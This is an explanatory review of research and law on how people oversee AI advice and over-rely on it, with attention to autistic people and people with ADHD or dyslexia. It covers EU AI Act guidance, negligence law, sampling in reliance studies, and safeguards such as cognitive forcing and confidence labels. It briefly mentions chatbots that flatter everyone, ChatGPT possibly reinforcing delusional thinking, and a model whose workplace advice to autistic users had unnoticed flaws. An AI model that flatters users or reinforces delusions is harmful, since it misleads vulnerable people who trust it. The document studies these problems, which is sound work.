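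Article 5 treats disability as a source of vulnerability. It bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if the AI materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This ban already applies, and it can protect ordinary chatbot users as well as people an AI makes decisions about. But it would probably not help with most misplaced trust, because a chatbot that flatters everyone does not obviously exploit anyone's disability, and most AI errors that people accept do not cause significant harm.

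According to the law firm Holla, the European Commission's official interpretation of Article 5 explicitly assumes that people in the protected situations are generally less able to recognise or counteract manipulation by AI. If that includes autistic people, it conflicts with Hartman and Hartman's argument that autistic people are less easily swayed by others. The Commission may be right about some disabilities and wrong about others. A ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities would make sense even if most disabled people were no easier to manipulate than anyone else.

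### Guidance and negligence law

Guidance could fill the gaps in the Act, and Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. In its example, an insulin pump proposes the wrong dose because of a faulty sensor, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking. The example supports having a doctor check the dose, but not any particular way of helping different doctors notice the mistake.

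According to AESIA's guide, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more other checks and governance it needs. AESIA applies this principle to systems in general, but an employer could also apply it to individual overseers. If someone found it hard to monitor a system for long periods, the employer could add automatic alarms or a second reviewer instead of removing that person from the job. In December 2025, when AESIA last revised the guide, a European standard on human oversight was still in development. Such a standard could call for providers to test oversight tools on people with different cognitive profiles.

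Accessibility guidance comes closer to describing a varied group of overseers. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) argue in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* that a diverse group of reviewers can oversee AI effectively only if its interface is accessible and in plain language. They cite cognitive accessibility guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and several accessibility standards. They read these as stressing that information, including what human reviewers see, must be understandable as well as correct.

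Jerry and colleagues designed a system that adapts medication instructions for particular patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. Automatic checks measure whether each version is readable, factually correct and faithful to the original meaning. If a version fails a check, or the system is very uncertain, a person must review it before release. Reviewers can include medical experts, accessibility specialists and the users themselves. The design includes detailed profiles of the people who will read the instructions but distinguishes reviewers mainly by role, so a medical expert with ADHD would get no profile-based adjustments when reviewing. Jerry and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users, so their work supports the case for accessible oversight but does not show that it helps reviewers catch more errors.

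In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that oversight laws presume overseers have the "cognitive bandwidth" and technical insight to monitor very capable systems, which people in general lack. His objection is that the laws assume a superhuman overseer, not that they assume a neurotypical one. He wants courts to treat deployers as negligent if they make someone an overseer without designing the job around human cognitive abilities.

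Htin bases this proposal on a formula from American negligence law, B < P × L. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). This test could overlook a minority of overseers. Take an invented example in which a clearer display costs €5,000 and would lower the chance of a €1 million loss by one percentage point for every overseer. The display would prevent €10,000 in losses on average, so failing to buy it would be negligent.

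Now suppose the display helps only one overseer in ten. A deployer that doesn't know whether its overseer is one of them would expect to save only €1,000, and could reasonably decide against buying it. But if the deployer knows the display would help its overseer, the expected saving is €10,000 again. What counts as reasonable care could therefore depend on whether the overseer has disclosed a diagnosis or asked for an adjustment.

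### Who takes part in studies of reliance

Companies and regulators that want evidence for an oversight tool may turn to validation studies, experiments meant to show that a design or safeguard works. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies of appropriate reliance use lay people or crowd workers. Some of these participants are probably neurodivergent.

Jones and colleagues tested how far people follow chatbots that give right or wrong answers. Their first experiment shows how a sample can narrow in stages. They recruited 140 psychology students at their own university, then excluded 17: one had looked up answers, two had answered the initial questions in less than five seconds on average, and 14 had failed at least one of three attention checks. The remaining 123 had an average age of 21.6, and 88 were women. The researchers reported participants' gender and age but not their neurotype.

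A student sample probably leaves out some of the people who would find the task hardest. Universities select applicants partly on exam results, so people whose dyslexia or ADHD caused them the most trouble at school may be less likely to get in. The experiment also depended heavily on written English, with 33 written questions, including attention checks, and typed chatbot conversations that each lasted at most five minutes. A slow reader might see less of the chatbot's argument in that time, and some people might not volunteer.

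The attention checks looked like the other questions but were meant to be very easy. One asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", with 2 and 3 as the possible answers. Someone with dyslexia might get this wrong while paying full attention, because the question partly tests spelling.

Most of the 14 students probably failed only one attention check. Before the exclusions, participants got 96% of the checks right. With 140 participants and three checks each, that leaves about 17 wrong answers among the 14 students.

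Researchers have good reason to use attention checks when they study how chatbots persuade people, because random clicks are no evidence of persuasion and may hide a real effect. The case is weaker when they study how well human oversight works, because real workplaces include inattentive people. An overseer whose mind wanders can still click "accept". Excluding such people from a study may therefore make oversight look more reliable than it is.

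These exclusions can change an average only by a limited amount. Suppose researchers excluded a tenth of their original sample, and 40% of the remaining participants followed the AI's wrong advice. The rate for the full sample would be 46% if everyone excluded would have followed the advice, and 36% if none of them would have.

The exclusions matter more for conclusions about a small group. Suppose 14 of 140 participants had ADHD, and 4 of them failed an attention check, compared with 10 of the other 126. The share of people with ADHD in the sample would fall only slightly, from 10% to 8%. But the 10 who remained would probably be more attentive than the original 14, so a researcher who studied only them might underestimate how ADHD affects oversight.

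People with ADHD plausibly fail attention checks more often, since lasting inattention can be part of the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues did not report which participants had ADHD, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens. People who volunteer for a short experiment may also concentrate better than they do in everyday life. The hypothesis is untested, but researchers could test it by giving the same checks to people with and without an ADHD diagnosis and comparing how many fail. Until then, they could report their results both with and without the people they excluded.

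Carik and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 to 20% of people are neurodivergent, but the share in online panels may be different. Working from home at flexible hours might attract some neurodivergent people, while long written tasks and attention checks might put off or exclude others. The simplest way to find out is to ask participants. But a diagnosis is sensitive health information, so researchers would need consent and a good reason to collect it, and some people would prefer not to answer.

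Asking participants whether they are neurodivergent would not be enough in a study as small as Jones and colleagues' first experiment. If 15% of its 123 participants were neurodivergent, that would be about 18 people, with different diagnoses. A comparison of these 18 with the other 105 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations as reliably, researchers would need about 175 people with a particular diagnosis and 175 without it. They are unlikely to find that many people with one diagnosis by adding a question to an ordinary study, so they would have to recruit them specifically.

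## Does reliance on AI advice vary with traits and diagnoses?

Researchers know more about how trust in machines varies with personality than with diagnosis, probably in part because people with a diagnosis are harder to recruit. The personality findings cannot replace research on diagnosis, but they give some idea of how large such differences are and how often they fail to replicate.

### Personality, control and memory

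Psychologists studied trust in automation for decades before chatbots existed, often in aircraft, hospitals and nuclear plants. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) cites Hoff and Bashir's review of 127 of these studies, which grouped influences on trust into the person's disposition, the situation and what the person has learned. Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system.

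Researchers call an operator complacent if she trusts a machine more than its reliability justifies, and so checks it too little. This describes how someone treats a particular machine, and does not show that some people are complacent by nature. Three years before the release of ChatGPT, Sheridan hypothesized, without data, that people would differ more in their trust as automation became more intelligent, because trusting a machine would become more like trusting another person.

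Many studies have looked for links with the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious and moody). *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* (Grinschgl and Neubauer, 2022) summarises studies that together linked all five traits to trust in automation, though the traits differed from study to study. Extraverts trusted automated driving less in one study and were more willing to trust machines in another. People high in openness trusted automated driving less in one study, and in a simulator they monitored the car more often and took over earlier. Another study of automated driving found no link with openness.

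Grinschgl and Neubauer also measured general trust in AI among 467 people and found no relationship with any of the Big Five personality traits. The largest correlation was −0.12, for conscientiousness, which would explain less than 2% of the variation in trust even if it were real. Older people trusted AI slightly less (r = −0.17). These correlations concern stated trust, not reliance.

*The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* (Sharan and Romano, 2020) came closer to measuring behaviour by using a card game. In the game, 171 adults guessed ten times whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. A third received no suggestions, a third received suggestions supposedly from earlier players, and a third received suggestions supposedly from an AI. People followed the AI's suggestions more than the other players'.

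Sharan and Romano also measured locus of control, which is the extent to which people attribute what happens to them to their own actions (internal) or to luck and other people (external). Participants with a more internal locus followed fewer suggestions from either source, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The suggestions were right only by chance, so ignoring them didn't hurt participants' results. These participants might have followed better advice, which would mean they were well calibrated, or they might have ignored that too.

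Working memory has a more consistent link with the use of tools. Grinschgl and Neubauer cite studies in which people with lower working-memory capacity did more cognitive offloading, which means using something external for part of a mental task, such as storing a shopping list on a phone. People with ADHD score lower on working-memory tests on average, so they may also offload more to AI, though the studies used ordinary computers and tablets. Offloading is also different from over-reliance, since someone who forgets appointments is better off keeping them on a phone. The risk with AI is that the information it stores or generates may be wrong, and people who rely on it to remember things may remember less that would help them notice the error.

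### Why more trust did not make dermatologists better overseers

The 2025 experiment with dermatologists is more useful than these studies because Küper and colleagues measured trust and responses to both right and wrong advice in the same people. Dermatologists who trusted the system more accepted more of its right advice (higher relative AI reliance) but were also easier to mislead (lower relative self-reliance).

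Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance. Those percentages are almost certainly too high, because the test statistics printed beside them imply about 6% and 4%. The square roots of the implied values are 0.24 and 0.21, so the published figures look like correlations that should have been squared. Trust still explained some of the variation among dermatologists, but most of it had other causes.

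Each extra point of trust on the five-point scale went with an increase of about 5 percentage points in relative AI reliance and a drop of about 7 points in relative self-reliance. If trust caused these differences, raising every dermatologist's trust by one point would lead to about 69 more right final answers in the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and about 40 fewer in the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The net gain would be about 29 right answers out of 5,352.

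Even that small gain depends on the AI being right about 80% of the time, which gives people far more chances to benefit from its advice than to be misled by it. If the AI were right less than about 69% of the time, and nothing else changed, the same rise in trust would make the final answers less accurate. It would also lead the dermatologists to accept more of the AI's errors, however accurate the AI was.

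Raising trust cannot by itself improve calibration, because it makes a doctor readier to move towards the AI's rating without making her better at telling a good rating from a bad one. To be better calibrated, she has to trust the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong, which requires some clue about the case in front of her. Similarly, if autistic people turned out to trust AI less than others, a campaign to raise their trust might help them accept more good advice, but they would probably accept more bad advice as well.

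The experiment cannot prove that trust caused the reliance. The dermatologists rated their trust after the task, so those who often followed the AI may have reported more trust partly because they had followed it.

Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists with a greater general propensity to trust technology trusted this system more, and through that trust they accepted more of its right advice and resisted less of its wrong advice. The effects were small, with each extra point of propensity associated with a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in right advice accepted and a fall of about 3 points in wrong advice resisted. This conflicts with a suggestion in Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation that people who are disposed to trust also understand better when trust is deserved.

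Experienced dermatologists trusted the system less than their junior colleagues did. They accepted less of its right advice and resisted more of its wrong advice, but their answers were no more accurate, with or without the AI. Enthusiasm for technology, belief in one's own ability to control it, and need for cognition had no detectable effect on reliance. The first two did have an effect in an earlier study by Küper and Krämer, in which lay people assigned paintings to art periods. Perhaps people fall back on their general attitudes to technology when they know little about the subject. If so, a trait or diagnosis that predicts reliance among students may not predict it among professionals.

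Dermatologists' confidence in their first answers did seem to go with better calibration. Those who were confident resisted more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, and they tended to be confident when they were correct. But the researchers inferred confidence from the slider's position, counting the outer fifth at each end as confident. Answers near the middle always counted as wrong, so part of the link between confidence and accuracy comes from the scoring.

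### Whether people know how much the AI swayed them

An overseer who realises that an AI has influenced her can go back and check. Several recent experiments suggest that people in general are poor at noticing this influence. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants rated an unhelpful chatbot at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

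AI advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. The researchers prepared the AI's plans in advance and deleted one key step from each. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan. Those who chose to see it tended to be less confident in themselves beforehand and more confident in AI. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive the plan or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step.

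The random assignment shows that the advice caused the rise in confidence. Without it, the rise might have reflected confident people using the advice differently. Whether confidence rises or falls may depend on what the person hands over to the system. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that people became underconfident when a system supported both their memory and their judgement.

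Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, measured awareness more directly. Ren gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 problems in reasoning, reading data and judging whether claims were credible. Two-thirds of the students could consult ChatGPT after giving a first answer, and its final recommendation was right about 67% of the time. After each problem, these students rated how much the AI had influenced them, and Ren compared the ratings with whether their final answers matched the AI's. The two were only weakly correlated (0.24) among students who used ChatGPT freely. The correlation was 0.51 among students who first had to answer three questions about their own reasons and the AI's evidence.

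Ren concludes that the students who used ChatGPT freely tended to underestimate their reliance, but the method cannot show this. It converts the measures of felt influence and actual behavior to standard scores, which always average zero. These scores can show that one group felt less influenced than another, relative to what each group did, but not that either group underestimated its reliance.

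The paper's figures for behaviour are also inconsistent. It reports that students with free access gave the same answer as the AI on 59% of problems. But it also reports that they got 72% of problems right overall and accepted 62% of the AI's wrong recommendations, which would require them to agree with the AI at least 81% of the time. The 59% may be the rate at which they switched to the AI's answer, which the paper gives as 58.6%. This inconsistency makes the correlation of 0.24 less certain.

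None of these experiments recorded neurotype, but they affect how researchers should study it. Suppose dyslexic people reported relying on AI more than non-dyslexic people did. They might follow its advice more often, or they might follow it just as often but be more aware of doing so, perhaps because they have spent years thinking about which tools they need. Researchers would have to measure behaviour to tell which explanation is right.

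### Habitual users and inaccurate answers

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who consult an AI every day learn its weaknesses or stop looking for them. They ran one experiment with 338 students and a second with 563 online workers. Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by an AI model. For half of the participants, the researchers had altered medical details in the AI's version, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants could spot the changes without medical knowledge by comparing the two texts. They then rated their trust in the AI's version and completed a questionnaire about how much they depended on AI in general.

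People who reported more dependence trusted the AI's text more, especially when it was wrong. In the second experiment, someone with average dependence trusted accurate texts about 0.2 points more than inaccurate ones on a five-point scale. The researchers' model implies that this gap grows to about 0.66 points for someone one point below average on the dependence scale, and that someone one point above average trusts inaccurate texts slightly more than accurate ones. The pattern was similar in the first experiment.

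The finding is worrying, but it has several possible explanations. Dependence may make people less careful, or difficulty comparing two texts may lead people to depend on AI. Ahmed and colleagues measured dependence but did not change it, so they cannot say which came first. Two of the four trust questions in the second experiment were about AI tools in general, such as "I trust AI tools", and a habitual user may agree with these regardless of the text shown. In the first experiment, the questionnaires for trust and dependence overlapped so much that they may not have measured separate things. Participants also did not have to act on the instructions, so the study shows weaker calibration of trust but did not test reliance.

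Ren's data include a small piece of behavioural evidence that also supports this. Students who had used AI more often before the experiment accepted more of its wrong recommendations, and the odds rose by about 20% for each standard deviation of prior use. Students who rated themselves better at evaluating AI output accepted fewer, by a similar margin. Frequent use and skilled use therefore seem to have opposite effects, and the same person can be both a frequent and a skilled user.

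### What surveys of AI use can show

If habitual users are worse at noticing errors, it matters whether neurodivergent people use AI more, and there is some evidence that they do. CIO's *Can AI thrive without neurodivergent talent?* (2026), a column by an executive of the American non-profit Understood.org, cites the organisation's survey of over 2,000 US adults, which found that 78% of neurodivergent employees use AI tools at work, compared with 59% of neurotypical employees. The column also gives the share of US adults who identify as neurodivergent as nearly one in three, well above the 15 to 20% that Carik and colleagues cite. If the survey used the same broad definition, many of its neurodivergent respondents may have no diagnosis.

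The survey does not show that neurodivergent workers over-rely on AI, even when combined with the findings on dependence, because it measured who uses AI and not how they respond to its mistakes. Suppose a dyslexic employee asks an AI 40 questions a week, her colleague asks 10, and a tenth of the answers to each are wrong. If she accepts one of her four wrong answers and he accepts his only one, he accepts a larger share of the errors even though she uses AI four times as much.

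Heavier use can still do more harm even when judgement is the same. If both employees accepted half of the wrong answers they received, she would accept two a week and he would accept one a fortnight. Their employer would have a reason to give her better checking tools, but would be wrong to conclude that she was worse at checking. A log of how often each group agreed with the AI would not show whether the groups differed in judgement either. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement does not show how the advice affected anyone.

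The reasons for using AI may also differ between groups. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identify as autistic. Some used ChatGPT to get started on tasks, regulate their emotions or translate between autistic and neurotypical ways of communicating. One user valued being able to "outsource your executive functions", such as planning and starting tasks. An AI that breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps can help a great deal, and a poor list of steps is easy to notice. The researchers also describe serious risks, including that ChatGPT might reinforce delusional thinking. But people who post about ChatGPT are not typical of those who use it, and the researchers did not compare the posts with those of non-autistic users.

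The CIO column, by contrast, argues that people who use a tool regularly "really interrogate it" and find faults that others never reach, which would make neurodivergent employees better overseers. This is possible, but the column gives no evidence that they catch more errors, and the results from Ahmed and colleagues and from Ren give some reason to doubt it.

### The missing comparison

To settle this question, researchers would have to give people with and without a diagnosis the same mix of right and wrong AI advice, then compare the groups' relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Searches have found no such experiment on autism, ADHD or dyslexia, but those for ADHD and dyslexia were less thorough and may have missed one.

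There is no known estimate of how often autistic people follow an AI's wrong advice, or reject its right advice, compared with non-autistic people. Such estimates are also missing for people with ADHD, dyslexia or more than one of these diagnoses. Without them, nobody can say whether any of these groups over-relies on AI, under-relies on it or does neither.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) made a similar comparison between two other groups, experienced tutors and crowd workers, who made decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the crowd workers were wrong more often than the tutors. Adding the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to be wrong in these cases, but highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. People who saw no AI suggestions made fewer errors on the same questions, so the wrong advice probably caused some of the mistakes.

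The gap between tutors and crowd workers shows why a comparison by diagnosis would need care. Tutors know more about tutoring, so they can check the AI's suggestions against that knowledge. If an experiment compared autistic software engineers with non-autistic students, it might find a large difference in reliance that had nothing to do with autism. Researchers would need to match the groups on education, knowledge of the task and experience with AI, or at least measure these and adjust for them.

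### Autistic workers and a chatbot's advice

The study closest to the missing experiment concerns advice about communication at work. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, recruited 11 autistic adults aged 20 to 50, nine of them women. They had worked in jobs ranging from food service to investment banking, and most had a university degree.

Each participant discussed real questions from work with two chatbots, in four sessions of up to ten minutes. One chatbot, Paprika, was OpenAI's GPT-4. The other, Pepper, was a graduate student with three years of work experience who had taken advice on how to support a neurodivergent colleague. The researchers told participants that both were automated so that nobody would worry about offending a person. Participants rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 after every session.

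| Average rating | Language model | Human posing as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understanding of the participant | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Intention to use it in future | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred the language model overall, and seven said they would make it a main source of help with communication at work. The model's replies were initially faster and longer than the human's, which might have explained the preference. For the last five participants, the researchers therefore delayed the model's replies and kept them close to the human's usual length, but the model still received higher ratings.

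Jang and colleagues then asked a counsellor and job coach who specialises in neurodivergent job-seekers to read the conversations. She thought much of the model's advice was close to what she would give, and called its suggestion to keep written records of a conflict "great, actually, perfect". But she also found advice that might mislead an autistic person, such as to be approachable, with no explanation of what that involves. The advice also tended to rely on difficult conversations going well, so someone who followed the script for requesting an adjustment at work would not know what to do if the supervisor refused. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) gives another example, in which the model advised a user who wanted to make friends to walk up to people and start talking.

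The counsellor found the human's answers satisfactory and had no such reservations about them. The participants therefore preferred the adviser that the specialist doubted more. In some cases their trust may have been misplaced. For example, a worker could be worse off if the model's answer led her to expect, wrongly, that her supervisor would agree.

There are reasons not to conclude more than that. The participants were comparing the model with the help they had, and five said they had nobody to turn to about communication at work. The participant quoted in the paper's title said she trusted the model because "not every company or business is inclusive". She was saying that it was safer than her employer, not that its advice was correct. When participants listed what they liked about the model, nine mentioned its clear formatting, seven its speed and six its privacy, all of which someone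 could value while being sceptical of its advice.

Four participants said that the model tended to assume facts about their situation where the human would have asked a question, and that this made them less confident that its advice applied to them. Two participants were reluctant to use the model for many of their problems because they wanted to be sure that their own voice came across.

The specialist's view can't be treated as the correct answer, either. She was one person, and Jang and colleagues note that practitioners like her often encourage clients to conform to neurotypical expectations, which some autistic people reject. When she and a participant disagreed about a piece of advice, they may have had different goals and both been right, unlike a dermatologist and an AI that disagree about a lesion.

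The study also had no non-autistic participants. Language models give clear, polite and well-organised answers to everyone, so non-autistic workers might have preferred the model by the same margin. The researchers did not record whether anyone followed the advice. The study shows that some autistic workers strongly prefer a language model's help, and that some of this help has flaws they may not notice. It cannot show whether they over-rely on that help, or do so more than other people.

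*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite gap, because its 12 participants were all neurotypical. They chatted with an AI character that took language literally and spoke directly, as many autistic people do, and most thought it portrayed autism accurately. Haroon and colleagues take this as a sign that users may readily accept an AI's misrepresentations of disability. But a board of autistic advisers had helped design the character, so the participants may have been right. Most of them could not check the portrayal from their own experience, just as the autistic workers could not check some of the advice they received.

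## Do safeguards against over-reliance work equally well for everyone?

A safeguard that helps only some users can create a gap between groups that previously relied on an AI to the same extent. Suppose everyone accepts 60% of an AI's wrong answers, and a designer adds a short delay before each answer appears. Nine in ten users spend the delay thinking and now accept 40%. The rest lose track of the question while waiting and accept 70%. The average falls from 60% to 43%, so the delay appears to work, even though it has made a tenth of users worse overseers.

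An ordinary experiment would probably miss this harm. If 100 people used each version and each person saw one wrong answer, 60 would accept it without the delay and 43 with it, a statistically significant improvement. Only about ten people in each group would be users whom the delay harms, and the number of them accepting the wrong answer would rise from six to seven, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

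A characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect is called a moderator. To find one, researchers have to measure the characteristic and test whether the safeguard's effect varies with it. Several teams have tested need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) this way, but no known experiment has tested autism, ADHD or dyslexia.

### The first check for unequal benefits

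Cognitive forcing uses interface features to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing designs and checked whether they helped some people more than others.

Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices, and it identified the main source of carbohydrate correctly 75% of the time. In the simple versions of the tool, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The forcing designs worked as follows:

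- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Update: the participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers analysed data from 199 people after excluding another 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate. This exclusion rule may remove inattentive overseers, as an attention check would.

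When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrate, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple versions and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The share who named the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% on the same questions without AI. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed (56% and 57%), which suggests that the forcing designs also led people to reject slightly more good advice.

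The researchers then split the participants in half by their scores on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrate. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100.

| | High need for cognition, simple | High need for cognition, forcing | Low need for cognition, simple | Low need for cognition, forcing |
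|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Named the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

The fall from 77% to 57% was statistically significant, and the fall from 50% to 37% was not. Partly because of results like this, Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing is more beneficial for people high in need for cognition. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ, and the paper reports no test of the difference.

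The paper's figures allow a rough comparison. Over-reliance fell by 20 percentage points in the high group and 13 in the low group, a gap of 7 points (95% confidence interval about −14 to 28). The forcing designs could therefore have helped the high group much more, or the low group somewhat more. The evidence for a gap is a little stronger on a harder measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement. On that measure the high group improved by 9 points and the low group by about 3, but the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points.

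Whether the safeguard worked equally well for both groups also depends on the choice of scale. In relative terms it did, since both groups followed wrong advice about 26% less often with the forcing designs.

Without a forcing design, the low group followed wrong advice less often than the high group. Their rate (50%) was lower even than the high group's rate with a forcing design (57%). But the low group also made more mistakes of their own, so they did not necessarily oversee the AI better. Someone who replaces the AI's wrong ingredient with a different wrong ingredient has not relied on the AI, but has not corrected it either. An experiment on dyslexia or ADHD that measured only over-reliance could therefore make a group look like better overseers even if they caught no more errors.

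### Later experiments on need for cognition

Later research has not settled whether need for cognition changes how well safeguards work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. By contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested people who predicted loan approvals with an AI's help. It found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people high and low in need for cognition.

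Need for cognition may be the wrong thing to measure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout the experiment, but that neither need for cognition nor the Big Five personality traits predicted it well. Attention, working memory or reading might explain these consistent differences between people, but nobody seems to have tested this.

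The details of a forcing design can matter as much as who uses it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Over-reliance was lowest with the questions about assumptions alone and highest with the "what if" questions alone. No other difference was significant, so neither set of questions clearly beat having none in the simple comparisons. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful.

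A second analysis, which adjusts for thinking style and experience with AI, appears to reverse the result. It estimates that the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the questions about assumptions as with no questions (odds ratio 0.45). It also estimates that feedback was more accurate on drafts with errors than on drafts without them, whereas the simple averages show the opposite. Both contradictions would disappear if the model had predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback, so a labelling mistake is a plausible explanation. In that case, the questions about assumptions did work better than no questions. But adjusting for thinking style does not test whether the questions help some thinkers more than others.

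### Feedback on how people use an AI

A safeguard can also tell people how they have been using the AI, without changing its advice. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) asked 704 UK adults to practise fraction arithmetic and then take a test without help. While practising, most could consult an AI that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request.

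Some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, a short note described what they had asked the AI to do and what this meant for their practice. It also pointed them to something to notice about their own understanding, with a question such as "could you have named the first step yourself?" Others received more points for correct answers if they had asked for less help.

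The feedback lowered the share of problems on which people asked for a complete answer by about 5 percentage points, and raised test scores by about 5 points, although the confidence interval for the score increase just includes zero. It seemed to work by breaking a habit, since people who had just asked for a complete answer asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it. The points made people use the AI less overall, but did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

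People differed greatly in how much they handed over. Among those who had the AI but neither intervention, 61% never asked for a complete answer. In the researchers' model, lasting differences between people accounted for 82% of the variation in these requests that remained after accounting for the interventions and the problems. Each extra point on a five-point scale of need for cognition was associated with about half the odds of asking for a complete answer. Confidence with fractions was an even stronger predictor, while trust in AI had no detectable effect. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* found a similar link among Chinese students: those higher in need for cognition reported handing less over to AI. The link disappeared for two of the offloading scale's three parts, those about handing over memory and thinking.

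Maier and colleagues tested directly whether any of the traits they measured changed the effect of the feedback, and found no detectable change. A direct test is better evidence than a comparison of two significance tests, but the estimates are imprecise, so this is still weak evidence that the feedback works equally well for everyone.

Overall, feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a complete answer by 0.47. If that figure holds for someone with average need for cognition, the best estimate of the multiplier is about 0.31 for a person one point above average and 0.72 for a person one point below. Feedback would then reduce these requests more for people higher in need for cognition, the same direction as in the experiment with meals. But for the person below average, the confidence interval for the moderator gives a range from about 0.29 to 1.8, and a value above 1 would mean that feedback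 made them more likely to ask for a complete answer. For test scores, the best estimate was in the opposite direction, with slightly larger gains for people lower in need for cognition.

The experiment also did not measure over-reliance, because a person who asks for the answer to a fraction problem and gets a correct one has missed some practice, but the AI has not misled them. The researchers recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 99% on earlier online tasks, so the sample may include few people who often fail attention checks.

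### Confidence labels

Another common safeguard is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with an AI that was right half the time. Each of the AI's answers had a high, medium or low confidence label. When the label fitted the answer (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

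The misleading labels led people to accept wrong answers that the AI marked as high-confidence and reject right ones that it marked as low-confidence. A person who ignored the labels would have avoided these errors, but would also have missed the benefit of the accurate labels. Some arguments about resistance to social influence might suggest that autistic people pay less attention to how confident an AI sounds. If so, whether this helps or hurts them would depend on how closely the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

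Fregosi and colleagues used words instead of percentages because people interpret the same number differently. For example, one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. Using words may be right for most people, but words are also open to interpretation.

### How safeguards might affect neurodivergent people

None of these experiments is known to have compared people by diagnosis, so any account of how their safeguards would affect autistic people or people with ADHD or dyslexia is inference. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as the result of a trade-off, in which people check an AI's answer when the benefit seems worth the effort. A forcing design changes how much effort each option takes, and the same design may require more effort from some people than from others.

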